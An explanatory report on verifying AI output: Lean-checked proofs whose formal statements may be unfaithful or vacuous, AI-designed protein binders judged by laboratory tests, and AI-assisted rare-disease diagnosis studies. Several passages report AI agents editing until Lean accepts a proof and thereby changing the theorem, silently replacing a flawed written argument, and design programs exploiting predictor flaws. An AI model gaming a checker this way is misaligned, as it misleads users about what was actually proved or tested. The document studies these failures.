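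One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain algebras determine the groups they come from. A critic soon objected that OpenAI's groups did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in the critique itself. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved, although the formal statement is only 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi found no public record of a qualified specialist reading those lines and explaining what they mean. OpenAI's records listed the release as reviewed by AI agents.

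This objection looks weaker than they suggest. They say the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, and if the kernel is sound, the groups meet the condition, however odd the argument looks. Any real problem would have to be in the other definitions, which include 21 more written only for this statement.

Kallel and El Louadi expect such disputes to multiply because AI makes proofs cheaper but does not create more specialists. Suppose a company spends $1 million on 500 proofs at $2,000 each, roughly the upper limit of what OpenAI reported per problem. If specialists in the field can spare 100 days a year in total and each statement takes two days to audit, they can audit only 50 a year. Machine checking also removes a safeguard, because a person checking a proof line by line would have noticed a senseless statement.

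The Riemann proof is a partial counterexample. It was far larger than the August proofs, yet the community settled whether it was valid in a day because the statement used definitions that experts had already examined. The bottleneck is therefore likely to be worst in fields whose basic terms are not yet in a shared library.

They also argue that no machine could ever check faithfulness. To compare a formal statement with an informal question mechanically, one would first have to formalize the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. This shows that faithfulness can't be proved the way a theorem can, but not that an AI would judge it less accurately than a person, who also has to compare the two without a proof.

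### A theorem that is true for the wrong reason

Suppose someone asks an AI to formalize and prove the claim that every whole number below 10 is prime. The claim is false, since 4 = 2 × 2. The AI expresses "n is below 10" as "n − 10 is below 0" and writes:

`theorem below_ten (n : ℕ) (h : n - 10 < 0) : Nat.Prime n := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)`

Lean accepts this. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. These include no negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, and 4 − 10 equals 0. The condition for *n* = 4 is then 0 < 0, which is false, and it is false for every other *n* too. A claim about all numbers that meet an impossible condition is *vacuously true*, because it has no counterexamples. The proof only shows that the condition is impossible, so it would work just as well with any other property in place of "prime".

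A formal statement that misstates the intended theorem does less damage if it is false, because a sound kernel will accept no proof of it. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Klowden and Tao point out that an AI could still use such a misstatement to produce a certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

Subtler slips can survive in careful work. Kallel and El Louadi describe one connected with the Kepler conjecture. The intended theorem limits the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* to

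π/√18 + c/r

with a single constant *c* for all packings. The version that Hales established lets *c* depend on the packing, which is a weaker claim. The slip does little harm to the main conclusion, since c/r shrinks to zero as the ball grows in either version. But someone who needed one constant for every packing would not have it.

### How often formal statements go wrong

*Paper2Lean* (2026) reports an audit of an AI system that translated 20 mathematical papers into Lean. Four experts compared 494 formal statements with the originals and judged 473 of them faithful, or 95.7%. Lean had accepted all 21 unfaithful statements, which came from seven of the papers. In one kind of failure, the system assumed a key fact that it should have derived.

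*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) includes a self-audit that lists 20 entries that prove less than the textbook theorem they are named after. In 11 of these, the theorem's conclusion is built into its assumptions, so the proof derives nothing.

The formal theorem sometimes differs from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard notes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. For a paper on a conjecture open since 1960, the Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

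Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two AI judges each graded it at least 9 out of 10. This test agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases. Lean accepted 198 translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2, but only 131 passed the full test. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the other 67 were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations Lean accepted did not match the textbook.

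The agent could revise its work after seeing Lean's error messages. This feedback produced most of its gain in accepted code, but nearly half of that gain was code that failed the test for faithfulness. An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can end up changing the theorem, because it is using acceptance by Lean as a proxy for faithfulness.

Newer models do much better. Among 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that passed Lean but failed the full test, a further review found only four real errors. However, the reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5 and another OpenAI model, and AI judges tend to favor answers like their own. Lean provided some independent support by proving that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent. Textbook statements also mostly use standard terms, while a research paper may need dozens of new definitions, any of which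 could be wrong.

### The written proof beside the formal one

Even a faithful statement with a valid formal proof does not certify the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

A chatbot was given an incorrect proof that factors an expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

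If success means only that Lean accepts the proof, an AI has good reason to repair or replace the original argument. It revises its draft until Lean's kernel accepts it, whether or not the draft still follows that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it establishes a weaker bound. In a second example, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper's intermediate steps still need ordinary review. Mathematicians who reuse a lemma from the paper may otherwise rely on a stronger version that nobody has checked.

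They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This worst-case result rules out a translator that is always faithful, but it gives little indication of how often a good one will fail on ordinary papers.

Checked proofs also provide limited evidence about unchecked ones. Since OpenAI's October release, three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. These retractions do not establish an error rate, because the other papers may contain undiscovered errors. The success of the formalized papers cannot be assumed for the rest either, since OpenAI may have formalized the ones whose arguments were easiest to complete. Kallel and El Louadi add that OpenAI did not publish how many problems it had attempted for the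 August results, so the proportion it solved is unknown.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep the part people must read as short as possible. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that put its main statements and the definitions they need in one 170-line file, less than 1% of the whole project. A tool called *comparator* then checks that the finished proof establishes exactly those statements, and the check works even if the author of the code tried to cheat.

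Shared libraries further reduce how much people need to read. Mathlib contains more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors, and many theorems depend on them, so a wrong definition has many chances to be noticed. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups that lacks this safeguard, because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence if most errors would have made the statement false, but it would not reveal an error that made the statement vacuous.

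AI could fill proof libraries much faster than people do. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. A library offers protection because people have examined and used its definitions, and producing definitions faster does not get them examined or used.

Test lemmas are small theorems that should be easy to prove if a statement or definition is right. For the claim about numbers below 10, a good test is to try to prove that at least one number meets the condition, which fails immediately. Another is to derive a consequence, such as that 4 is prime, which would require a proof that 4 − 10 is below 0. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) cites an automated method that scores formal statements by probing their consequences. Passing such tests makes an error less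 likely, but a definition can behave well on every example tested and still be wrong elsewhere.

In *back-translation*, an AI turns the formal statement into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original. This helps readers who don't know Lean. But an AI might render the faulty condition as "n is below 10" because that is what the author meant, which would hide the mistake. Bastounis and colleagues raise the same objection to back-translating whole proofs, because the back-translation also needs checking. A different model, or one that has not seen the original, should be less likely to fill in the intended meaning.

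One can also compare two independent translations by trying to prove in Lean that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs that had passed their test and obtained a proof for 113. The other 70 remain undecided because the search for a proof was limited. A proof shows that the two translations mean the same thing, though both could contain the same mistake.

### Is an unread proof knowledge?

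The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems verified in Lean but regards doing so as an appeal to authority. In his view, a mathematician knows a result only after studying it and becoming personally convinced, and skepticism also improves mathematicians' intuition. For example, someone who tries to picture a line crossing a circle three times will fail and see why two is the limit. Learning only that a proof has passed a machine check does not provide that experience.

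De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made a related argument about computer programs in 1979. They held that a theorem becomes trustworthy because people read, doubt, simplify and use it over many years, and that long mechanical verifications never go through this process. Kallel and El Louadi think the three were right about how people come to believe a theorem but wrong to conclude that mechanical checking was futile.

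*Asking the Right Question* (2026) defends relying on unread proofs. Its author wants to understand the statement, definitions and assumptions, but sees no need to keep every line of a generated proof in mind. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) adds that the effort saved on checking lines can go into judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. On the Riemann hypothesis, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but predicted that extracting its ideas would take years.

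Friedman's standard, applied strictly, would exclude much of what mathematicians already rely on, since they often cite theorems whose proofs they have not worked through. Human reading is also not obviously more reliable. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. An expert had been reading the draft for months, and within about eight hours of its posting, several people using AI models had reported problems in it. On the narrow question of whether a statement is true, a formal proof that several independent checkers accept is better evidence than a careful reader's approval, provided the formal statement matches the intended one.

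The objection is stronger if knowledge includes understanding why something is true. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give readers little sense of which steps mattered or where else the method might apply. This is no loss to an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to solve the next problem may lose most of what a proof is for. A clear strategy also makes an argument easier to repair. If a definition in a theorem's statement turned out to be slightly wrong, someone who understood the proof could probably judge whether it would still hold after the correction. With 17 million unread lines, the only practical option might be to ask the AI to try again.

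## Laboratory tests of AI-designed proteins

A laboratory can test an AI-designed protein by making it and measuring what it does. Like a proof checker, which can accept a proof that nobody has read, the laboratory provides an independent check, though a slower one. Designers can test only a small share of their candidates, and they usually choose these by an AI model's confidence. The laboratory results then show how reliable that confidence was.

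### From design to test

Much of this work concerns *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell. A typical design campaign has five steps:

1. A generative model proposes backbones, the three-dimensional paths that a new protein's chain could follow against the target.
2. A second model chooses amino acids that should fold into each backbone.
3. A structure predictor, such as AlphaFold, predicts the shape of the binder and target together. Researchers call this *co-folding*.
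4. The designers discard candidates if the predictor has low confidence in them or predicts a different shape from the intended one.
5. A laboratory makes the remaining proteins and measures whether they bind.

In the last step, a laboratory can fix the binder to a sensor and wash the target over it at increasing concentrations. Real binding gives a signal that rises with the concentration and fades after the target stops flowing. The result is a *dissociation constant*, the concentration at which the target occupies half of the binding sites. A lower value means tighter binding.

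Four confidence scores are common in the filtering step:

- **pLDDT** estimates, from 0 to 100, how accurately the predictor has placed each amino acid relative to its neighbors.
- **ipAE** estimates how far the binder is from its correct position relative to the target, so lower is better. It comes from the *predicted aligned error* (PAE), which covers every pair of positions in the structure.
- **ipTM** rates the placement of the two proteins relative to each other, from 0 to 1.
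- **ipSAE** does the same but counts only the pairs of positions that the predictor has placed with some confidence. According to skills.sh's *ipSAE Binder Ranking*, a software guide, loose regions away from the contact dilute ipTM, which makes ipSAE better at separating true complexes from false ones.

All four scores measure confidence in a predicted structure, not the probability that the protein will bind. Papers often call the share of designs that pass a filter based on these scores a "success rate", but this is only a proxy until a laboratory has tested the designs.

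### How well confidence predicts success

In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath and colleagues (2025) collected 3,766 designs that laboratories had already tested against 15 targets. They ran each design through several structure predictors and compared more than 200 features with the laboratory results. The single feature that best predicted binding was ipSAE from AlphaFold 3.

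They measured this by *average precision*. An analyst goes down the ranked list of designs, notes at each true binder what share of the designs so far have bound, and averages those shares. If the binders are first and fourth on the list, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. A random order scores roughly the share of all designs that bind. AlphaFold 3's ipSAE had 1.4 times the average precision of ipAE, the score many designers had been using. Adding physical measures, such as how closely the surfaces of the binder and target fit together, improved the predictions further, but performance varied between targets.

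*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports results for 3,532 of these designs across 13 targets. Of these, 391 bound, a base rate of 11%. Within each target, ranking designs by AlphaFold 3's ipSAE gave a mean average precision of 0.55. Newer predictors did better, with 0.62 for ESMFold2-Fast and 0.66 for a combination of three models. Filtering therefore helps a lot, but the ranked lists still mix binders with failures.

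Confidence is less informative about whether a protein can fold properly by itself. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, studied 614 designed proteins from 11 earlier projects. A design succeeded if cells could produce it, it dissolved, it stayed a single unit instead of clumping, and it had the intended mix of coils and sheets. By this standard, 269 designs (44%) succeeded. The scores had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5, and combining them did not significantly improve the predictions.

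Keeping the half of the designs with the highest pLDDT raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. (The starting figure is below 44% because the team left out 44 proteins with published structures.) The discarded half therefore had a success rate of about 21%, so the filter removed roughly a quarter of the successful designs. Garcia and colleagues also found no cutoff that worked for every kind of protein. Failed designs with easily predicted shapes often scored higher than successful designs with difficult ones.

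Evaluating a filter on designs it helped select creates a selective labels problem, because the rejected designs have no results. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a large older dataset whose designers had not used AlphaFold to choose what to test. The study kept the top 1% of designs according to each of several predictors. No predictor was best for every target, and different predictors found largely different binders. Requiring several predictors to agree would have discarded most of the real binders.

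Liu and colleagues also warn about design programs that repeatedly alter a protein to raise a predictor's confidence. Such a program may find sequences that score well only because of the predictor's flaws and would not bind in a laboratory. Checking them with a second, similar predictor may not reveal the problem. Their evidence is indirect because the older dataset contains no designs made this way, and they leave a direct test to future work.

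### How many designs to test

The number of tests needed for one success depends on the base rate and the filter. Suppose a filter passes 60% of binders and 20% of non-binders. The table shows the results of filtering 1,000 candidates for an ordinary target, where 10% bind, and 1,000 for a hard target, where 1% bind.

| | Ordinary target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Binders among 1,000 candidates | 100 | 10 |
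| Binders that pass the filter | 60 | 6 |
| Non-binders that pass the filter | 180 | 198 |
| Yield of tests after filtering | 25% | 2.9% |
| Average tests per binder, without filter | 10 | 100 |
| Average tests per binder, with filter | 4 | 34 |
| Tests for a 95% chance of a binder, without filter | 29 | 299 |
| Tests for a 95% chance of a binder, with filter | 11 | 101 |

The last two rows give the number of tests at which the chance of finding no binder falls to 5%, using the calculation behind the rule of three.

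The filter triples the odds that a tested design will bind, whatever the target. Even with the filter, the hard target needs about nine times as many tests as the ordinary one. A laboratory that ordered 11 designs for the hard target would have only about a 28% chance of finding a binder.

Designers therefore need a base rate for their own target, and published success rates vary widely. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* states that earlier methods generally succeeded with fewer than 1% of designs, or fewer than 0.01% for some targets. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports rates from 10% to 100%. In *ProteoCraft*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 82.9% for PD-L1, a much-studied target in cancer treatment. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) chose GM2A, which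 had no previously reported binder of this kind, and 9 of their 89 designs bound to it.

### A campaign that reported every failure

Shanehsazzadeh, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether the company's Claude models could run protein design campaigns without an expert. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview received the names of 16 targets and a protocol of about 16,000 words. The protocol described the tools and the selection criteria but didn't say where on each target the proteins should bind. In sessions of 24 or 48 hours, the models researched the targets, installed open-source design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins without knowing which model or campaign had produced each one or how it was ranked.

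Researchers tested 1,440 designs from across all the campaigns. One target clumped during the tests, which made the results for its 120 designs impossible to interpret. Of the other 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, a yield of 27%. The yield across all 1,440 would be 25% if none of the 120 bound and 33% if all of them did.

| Target | Designs that bound | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 (cell receptor) | 72 of 90 | 80% |
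| VEGF-A (growth factor) | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| IL-7Rα (cell receptor) | 49 of 90 | 54% |
| RBX1 (part of an enzyme) | 28 of 90 | 31% |
| Latent GDF-8 (inactive growth factor) | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Nipah G (virus surface protein) | 19 of 90 | 21% |
| EGFR (cell receptor) | 10 of 90 | 11% |
| TNFα (inflammatory signal) | 12 of 150 | 8% |
| BBF-14 (artificial protein) | 3 of 90 | 3% |
| 15-PGDH (enzyme) | 1 of 30 | 3% |
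| MBP (bacterial protein) | 0 of 90 | 0% |
| Four other targets together | 92 of 360 | 26% |

Even a laboratory measurement needs some interpretation. The two laboratories used different methods, and their results agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Shanehsazzadeh combined the results using a rule written after both sets were in. The choice of rule made little difference to the total, since one laboratory's own classification would have given 336 binders instead of 354.

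Claude's ranking was useful. Across 41 lists of 30 designs, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 44% of the top five and 28% of all 30. These averages can still mislead someone interested in a single target. If each design in the top five had an independent 44% chance of binding, testing all five would find at least one binder in about 39 of the 41 lists. The actual number was 27, because the successes were concentrated on certain targets.

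The confidence scores did little to predict which targets would be least successful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was between 0.68 and 0.70 for each of the three least successful targets and 0.72 for both VEGF-A and Nipah G. From the scores alone, a designer would have had no reason to expect a yield of 60% for VEGF-A and zero for MBP. The MBP test itself worked, since a known binder on the same plates gave a signal.

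The failure with BBF-14 may be due to its unfamiliarity, since it does not exist in nature and no natural proteins have evolved to bind to it. But MBP is a natural protein, and other teams have reported designed binders for both targets.

So it matters that the study reports every failure. If Shanehsazzadeh had left out the three worst targets, the yield would have risen from 27% to 32%, and the scores would have seemed to predict success more reliably. Other researchers also need the failures to test new filters, because they can't use a dataset of binders alone to measure how often a filter passes a protein that doesn't bind.

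The laboratories tested almost none of the candidates that Claude rejected, so the study can't show how many binders the filter missed. There is limited evidence from TNFα, for which the team ordered 30 extra designs from one campaign's pool, using the same kind of confidence scores. Two of them bound, as did two of the 30 designs that Claude had chosen from that pool.

Some of the 354 successes are also closely related. For example, all 12 TNFα binders come from four backbones. Counting only the best-ranked sequence for each backbone gives 200 binders out of 809, or 25%, so the overall success rate changes little.

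Human and AI teams had designed proteins for six of the targets in earlier competitions at one of the same laboratories. Claude's yield was clearly higher than the entrants' on four of these targets and about the same on two. On RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 entries. However, Claude could learn from what had worked, because its reading list included results from four of the competitions. Most of the 16 targets are also well studied, so the results are weaker evidence about obscure ones.

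### Confidence on unfamiliar molecules

Structure predictors are trained on published structures, so they may do well only on molecules similar to those. The best tests of this involve small, drug-like molecules attached to proteins. These tests use the same kind of co-folding model that binder designers rely on, though the model may perform differently on designed proteins.

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents Runs N' Poses, a test set of 2,600 complexes published after the training cutoff of four leading models, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. The team scored each complex's similarity to the closest training example by multiplying how much of the protein's binding pocket the two share by how closely their small molecules match in shape, chemistry and position. A complex that shares 80% of its pocket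 with a training example and whose molecule overlaps by half would score 40 out of 100.

All four models became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. A conventional physics-based program, given the correct shape of the pocket, did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. For the most familiar complexes, copying the molecule's position from the closest training example came fairly close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The models did somewhat better on unfamiliar complexes when the molecule resembled one that appears in many training structures, which suggests that more varied data would help. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* also found that co-folding models do poorly on new binding positions.

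An average over the whole test set can hide this problem. About three quarters of the molecules scored above 50 for similarity. In a subset of 2,073 complexes on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, 76 are in the least familiar group and 477 are in the most familiar. A laboratory that works on new kinds of molecules could reweight the results to match its own cases, but its estimate would then depend heavily on those 76 complexes.

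Similarity seemed to affect the models' accuracy more than the reliability of their confidence scores. At each level of similarity, Škrinjar and colleagues tried to use ipTM, a confidence score, to separate 250 correct predictions from 250 incorrect ones. The share classified correctly showed no clear relation to similarity. It was between 70% and 90% for Boltz-1 and below 75% for the other three models.

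A confident prediction can still be less trustworthy for unfamiliar molecules than for familiar ones. Suppose 75% of correct predictions and 25% of incorrect ones score above a cutoff at every level of similarity. If 80% of predictions for familiar molecules are correct, 92% of those above the cutoff will be correct. If only 20% of predictions for unfamiliar molecules are correct, the figure drops to 43%. The score separates right from wrong equally well in both groups, but the unfamiliar group has many more wrong predictions that could score above the cutoff. The test removed this difference by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions.

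The best ipTM cutoff also differs between models. It was 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, so a score of 0.9 would be above the cutoff for Chai-1 but below it for Protenix.

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly more encouraging conclusion in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had unpublished structures of 551 small molecules attached to Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19, and 489 were clear enough to use. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, compared with 40% for a conventional docking program. Accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a molecule resembled those in the training data.

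The two studies measured familiarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared only the chemistry of the small molecules. The protein was familiar, since up to 326 Mac1 structures were public before the models' training cutoffs. All the molecules also sit in the same pocket, where many make similar contacts, so Škrinjar and colleagues would probably have scored many of these complexes as familiar. Together, the results suggest that the models can often place a new molecule in a familiar pocket, but do much worse when its position in the pocket is new.

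Kim and colleagues found other signs that the models rely on learned patterns. In 20 structures, a loop of the protein moves about 8 ångströms (less than a millionth of a millimeter) to make room for the molecule. AlphaFold 3 missed this movement all 20 times, though it often placed molecules correctly even when it got the pocket wrong.

Every Mac1 molecule in the test was known to bind, and predicting whether a molecule binds at all proved harder. For three other proteins, Kim and colleagues used molecules that a docking program had picked from huge libraries and laboratories had then tested. AlphaFold 3's confidence separated binders from non-binders with AUCs of only 0.46 to 0.61, while the docking program's scores reached 0.71 to 0.79. The comparison somewhat favors docking, since it had helped choose the molecules. But these molecules were more varied and less like known ones than the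 Mac1 set, so this test is closer to the situation in which a designer most needs a reliable score.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of structures than Boltz-1. This made more of the test complexes familiar, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no improvement on the unfamiliar ones. On Mac1, Boltz-2 placed only 53% of the molecules correctly. Its separate estimate of binding strength was more useful and tracked measured strength better than AlphaFold 3's confidence did.

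The company Genesis (2026) reports that its Pearl system succeeded on 78% of 802 newer complexes, all involving a single viral protein. A complex counts as a success if the best of 25 predictions is correct, but a chemist who doesn't yet know the true structure can't tell which of the 25 is best.

### What a binding test leaves open

A binding test shows that two molecules stick together under laboratory conditions, but not whether they do so in the intended way. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes a small antibody, designed against the virus that causes COVID-19, that attached to the right site but in the wrong orientation. The error was found only by determining the structure experimentally. AlphaFold 3, released after the design work, predicted the real orientation, so a better filter would have caught the mistake. In the Claude study, nobody determined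 the structure of any design, although Shanehsazzadeh notes that binders that pass such filters have generally bound as intended.

A protein can attach to a receptor without blocking it, and nobody tested whether Claude's binders affect what their targets do. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* examined 1,758 binding proteins for use in engineered immune cells, which the binders guide to their targets. According to the paper, few earlier reports had offered guidance on making designed proteins effective in such treatments, beyond getting them to bind to a purified target.

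*Specificity* means binding to the target and not to other molecules. In the Claude study, five of the test plates included one unrelated protein as a control. A binder that does not bind this control could still attach to some of the thousands of other proteins in the body. Binders can also stick to copies of themselves. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* describes a tension between avoiding this and binding the target well.

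Assessing safety requires tests in living things, and a binder may behave differently in animals than in people. The laboratories also tested 233 binders against the mouse version of their target, and 130 bound to it. Only 2 of the 36 PD-L1 binders did. A mouse study of one of the other 34 could reveal some general toxicity, but little about the effects of blocking PD-L1. Later trials would need to determine whether the immune system attacks the new protein, how long it lasts in the blood and whether it helps patients.

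## Patient studies of rare-disease diagnosis

A laboratory can make a new protein and measure whether it binds to its target, but no single test shows whether a genetic variant, a difference in a patient's DNA, is causing the patient's illness. Researchers therefore have to score diagnostic AI against diagnoses that depend partly on expert judgment, and the patients who most need help often have no diagnosis at all.

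### How specialists confirm a genetic diagnosis

Everyone carries many genetic variants, nearly all harmless. Under the ACMG/AMP framework, which two American professional bodies published in 2015, specialists sort variants into five classes, from benign through "uncertain significance" to pathogenic. Suppose a child with muscle weakness has a variant that cuts a muscle protein short. The evidence that the variant causes the weakness is stronger if healthy people almost never carry it, if neither parent has it, and if other patients with it have the same kind of weakness. The evidence is weaker if a healthy brother also has the variant. "Likely pathogenic", the lowest class that normally supports a diagnosis, means it is more than 90% certain that the variant causes the disease.

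A certified laboratory then tests for the variant again, which can catch sequencing errors and mixed-up samples. Finally, the patient's doctors decide whether the variant explains the symptoms. For example, a child with seizures might carry a pathogenic variant for deafness. The classification and the laboratory result would both be right, but the variant would not explain the seizures.

Later evidence can add a diagnosis or overturn one. According to *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*, one major catalog of genetic diseases gains about 200 entries a year, so an old test result can lead to a diagnosis without new sequencing. Growing databases of the general population have ruled out many suspected variants as causes of disease, and expert groups that re-examine the link between a gene and a disease sometimes refute existing diagnoses.

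### The search through 376 unsolved cases

The OpenAI study of unsolved cases appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. It used o3 Deep Research, which newer models have since surpassed. According to OpenAI, the team gave the model a file on each patient with identifying details removed. The file described the patient's symptoms in a standard vocabulary, sometimes with a clinician's notes, and included a filtered table of genetic variants. The table showed how rare each variant was, its likely effect on the protein, its classification in a public database, and how clearly it showed up in the patient and available relatives. The team asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the reasons for it. At least two team members reviewed each candidate.

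The team first refined this method on solved cases. In a mixed set of 51, the model found the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 cases (94%). In a set of 57 neuromuscular cases, it did so for 45 (79%). In a third set of 15, it named the right gene every time but found both disease-causing variants in only 12. These scores may overstate the method's accuracy because the team used the cases to improve its prompt. They also come from cases that specialists had managed to solve.

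On the solved cases, the model's confidence scores averaged about twice as high where it was consistently right as where it was wrong or gave no answer. Reviewers then used the scores to decide where to look first in the unsolved cases. This was a sensible use of their time, but it means the unsolved cases can't fairly test the scores. If reviewers gave low-scoring proposals less attention, they were more likely to miss any correct ones.

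The unsolved cases came from four groups of patients:

| Group | Cases | Confirmed diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Total | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. Without the sudden deaths, which make up more than half of the total, it would be 9.1%. The psychosis figure comes from only two diagnoses, so the true rate for these patients could be anywhere from about 4% to 38%.

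Some of the diagnoses took more than looking up a variant in a table. For one child with psychosis, the model identified a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22, connected them with the child's heart, immune and developmental problems, and proposed that a piece of the chromosome was missing. Follow-up sequencing confirmed the deletion, which was not in the table. Although the model was prompted for a single gene, it sometimes proposed two that together explained a patient's symptoms better.

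Seven of the 18 diagnoses were "rediscoveries", which someone outside the research team had already made but which were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new to everyone. The seven are still useful evidence about the model because other people reached the same conclusions without it. As an inexpensive further test, the team could ask every patient's clinic about outside diagnoses. If the clinics reported 20, for example, the model would have found 7 of them, or 35%.

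### Why 4.8% is not an accuracy

The 4.8% yield doesn't show how often the model's proposals were right, which would require a count of the proposals. If reviewers followed up 40 proposals to reach 18 diagnoses, 45% were right, but if they followed up 300, only 6% were. The yield also doesn't show how much the model missed. If 20 of the patients had a cause that the model could have found in their files, it found 90% of them, but if 150 did, it found 12%.

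In some of the other 358 cases, the model's proposal was presumably wrong. In others, it may have been right, but the evidence was too weak to class the variant as likely pathogenic. Some of these illnesses may have no single genetic cause, and others may come from kinds of variant that the study did not examine systematically, such as long repeated stretches of DNA.

News coverage can omit these cases. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) says the researchers reviewed the data of 18 patients, which makes the search sound far more successful than it was. It also gives the researchers' figure of six to ten minutes per case for sifting through the information. That figure doesn't show how much work the method saves, because the study did not measure how long specialists spent on false leads.

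An older project did count the variants it sent for review. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes an automated search of 4,411 undiagnosed cases for rare variants already known to cause disease. The search returned an average of 1.45 variants per case, or about 6,400 in total. Experts had solved 120 cases (2.7%) when the paper appeared, or one for about every 53 variants.

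That project also shows why the OpenAI study needed a comparison group. A database search solved some old cases without a language model, and in several of OpenAI's successes a public database already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. An ordinary reanalysis might have found those too. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies in which reanalyzing unsolved cases, typically after about two years, solved 10% of them. OpenAI's yield is lower, but many of its cases had already been through several rounds of expert review, so comparing the yields doesn't show which method is better.

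### Cases that specialists solved later

Back-testing gets around the lack of known answers by using once-unsolved cases that have since been diagnosed. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on 90 patients from an American program that takes on some of the hardest cases in medicine. All 90 had been diagnosed between 2016 and 2024, after a median search of 7.6 years. The team gave the models the summary in each patient's file at intake and asked for lists of possible diseases. Two physicians scored the lists without knowing which model had written them.

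| | Exact diagnosis | Exact or very close |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Clinical review by the program's physicians | 5.6% | – |

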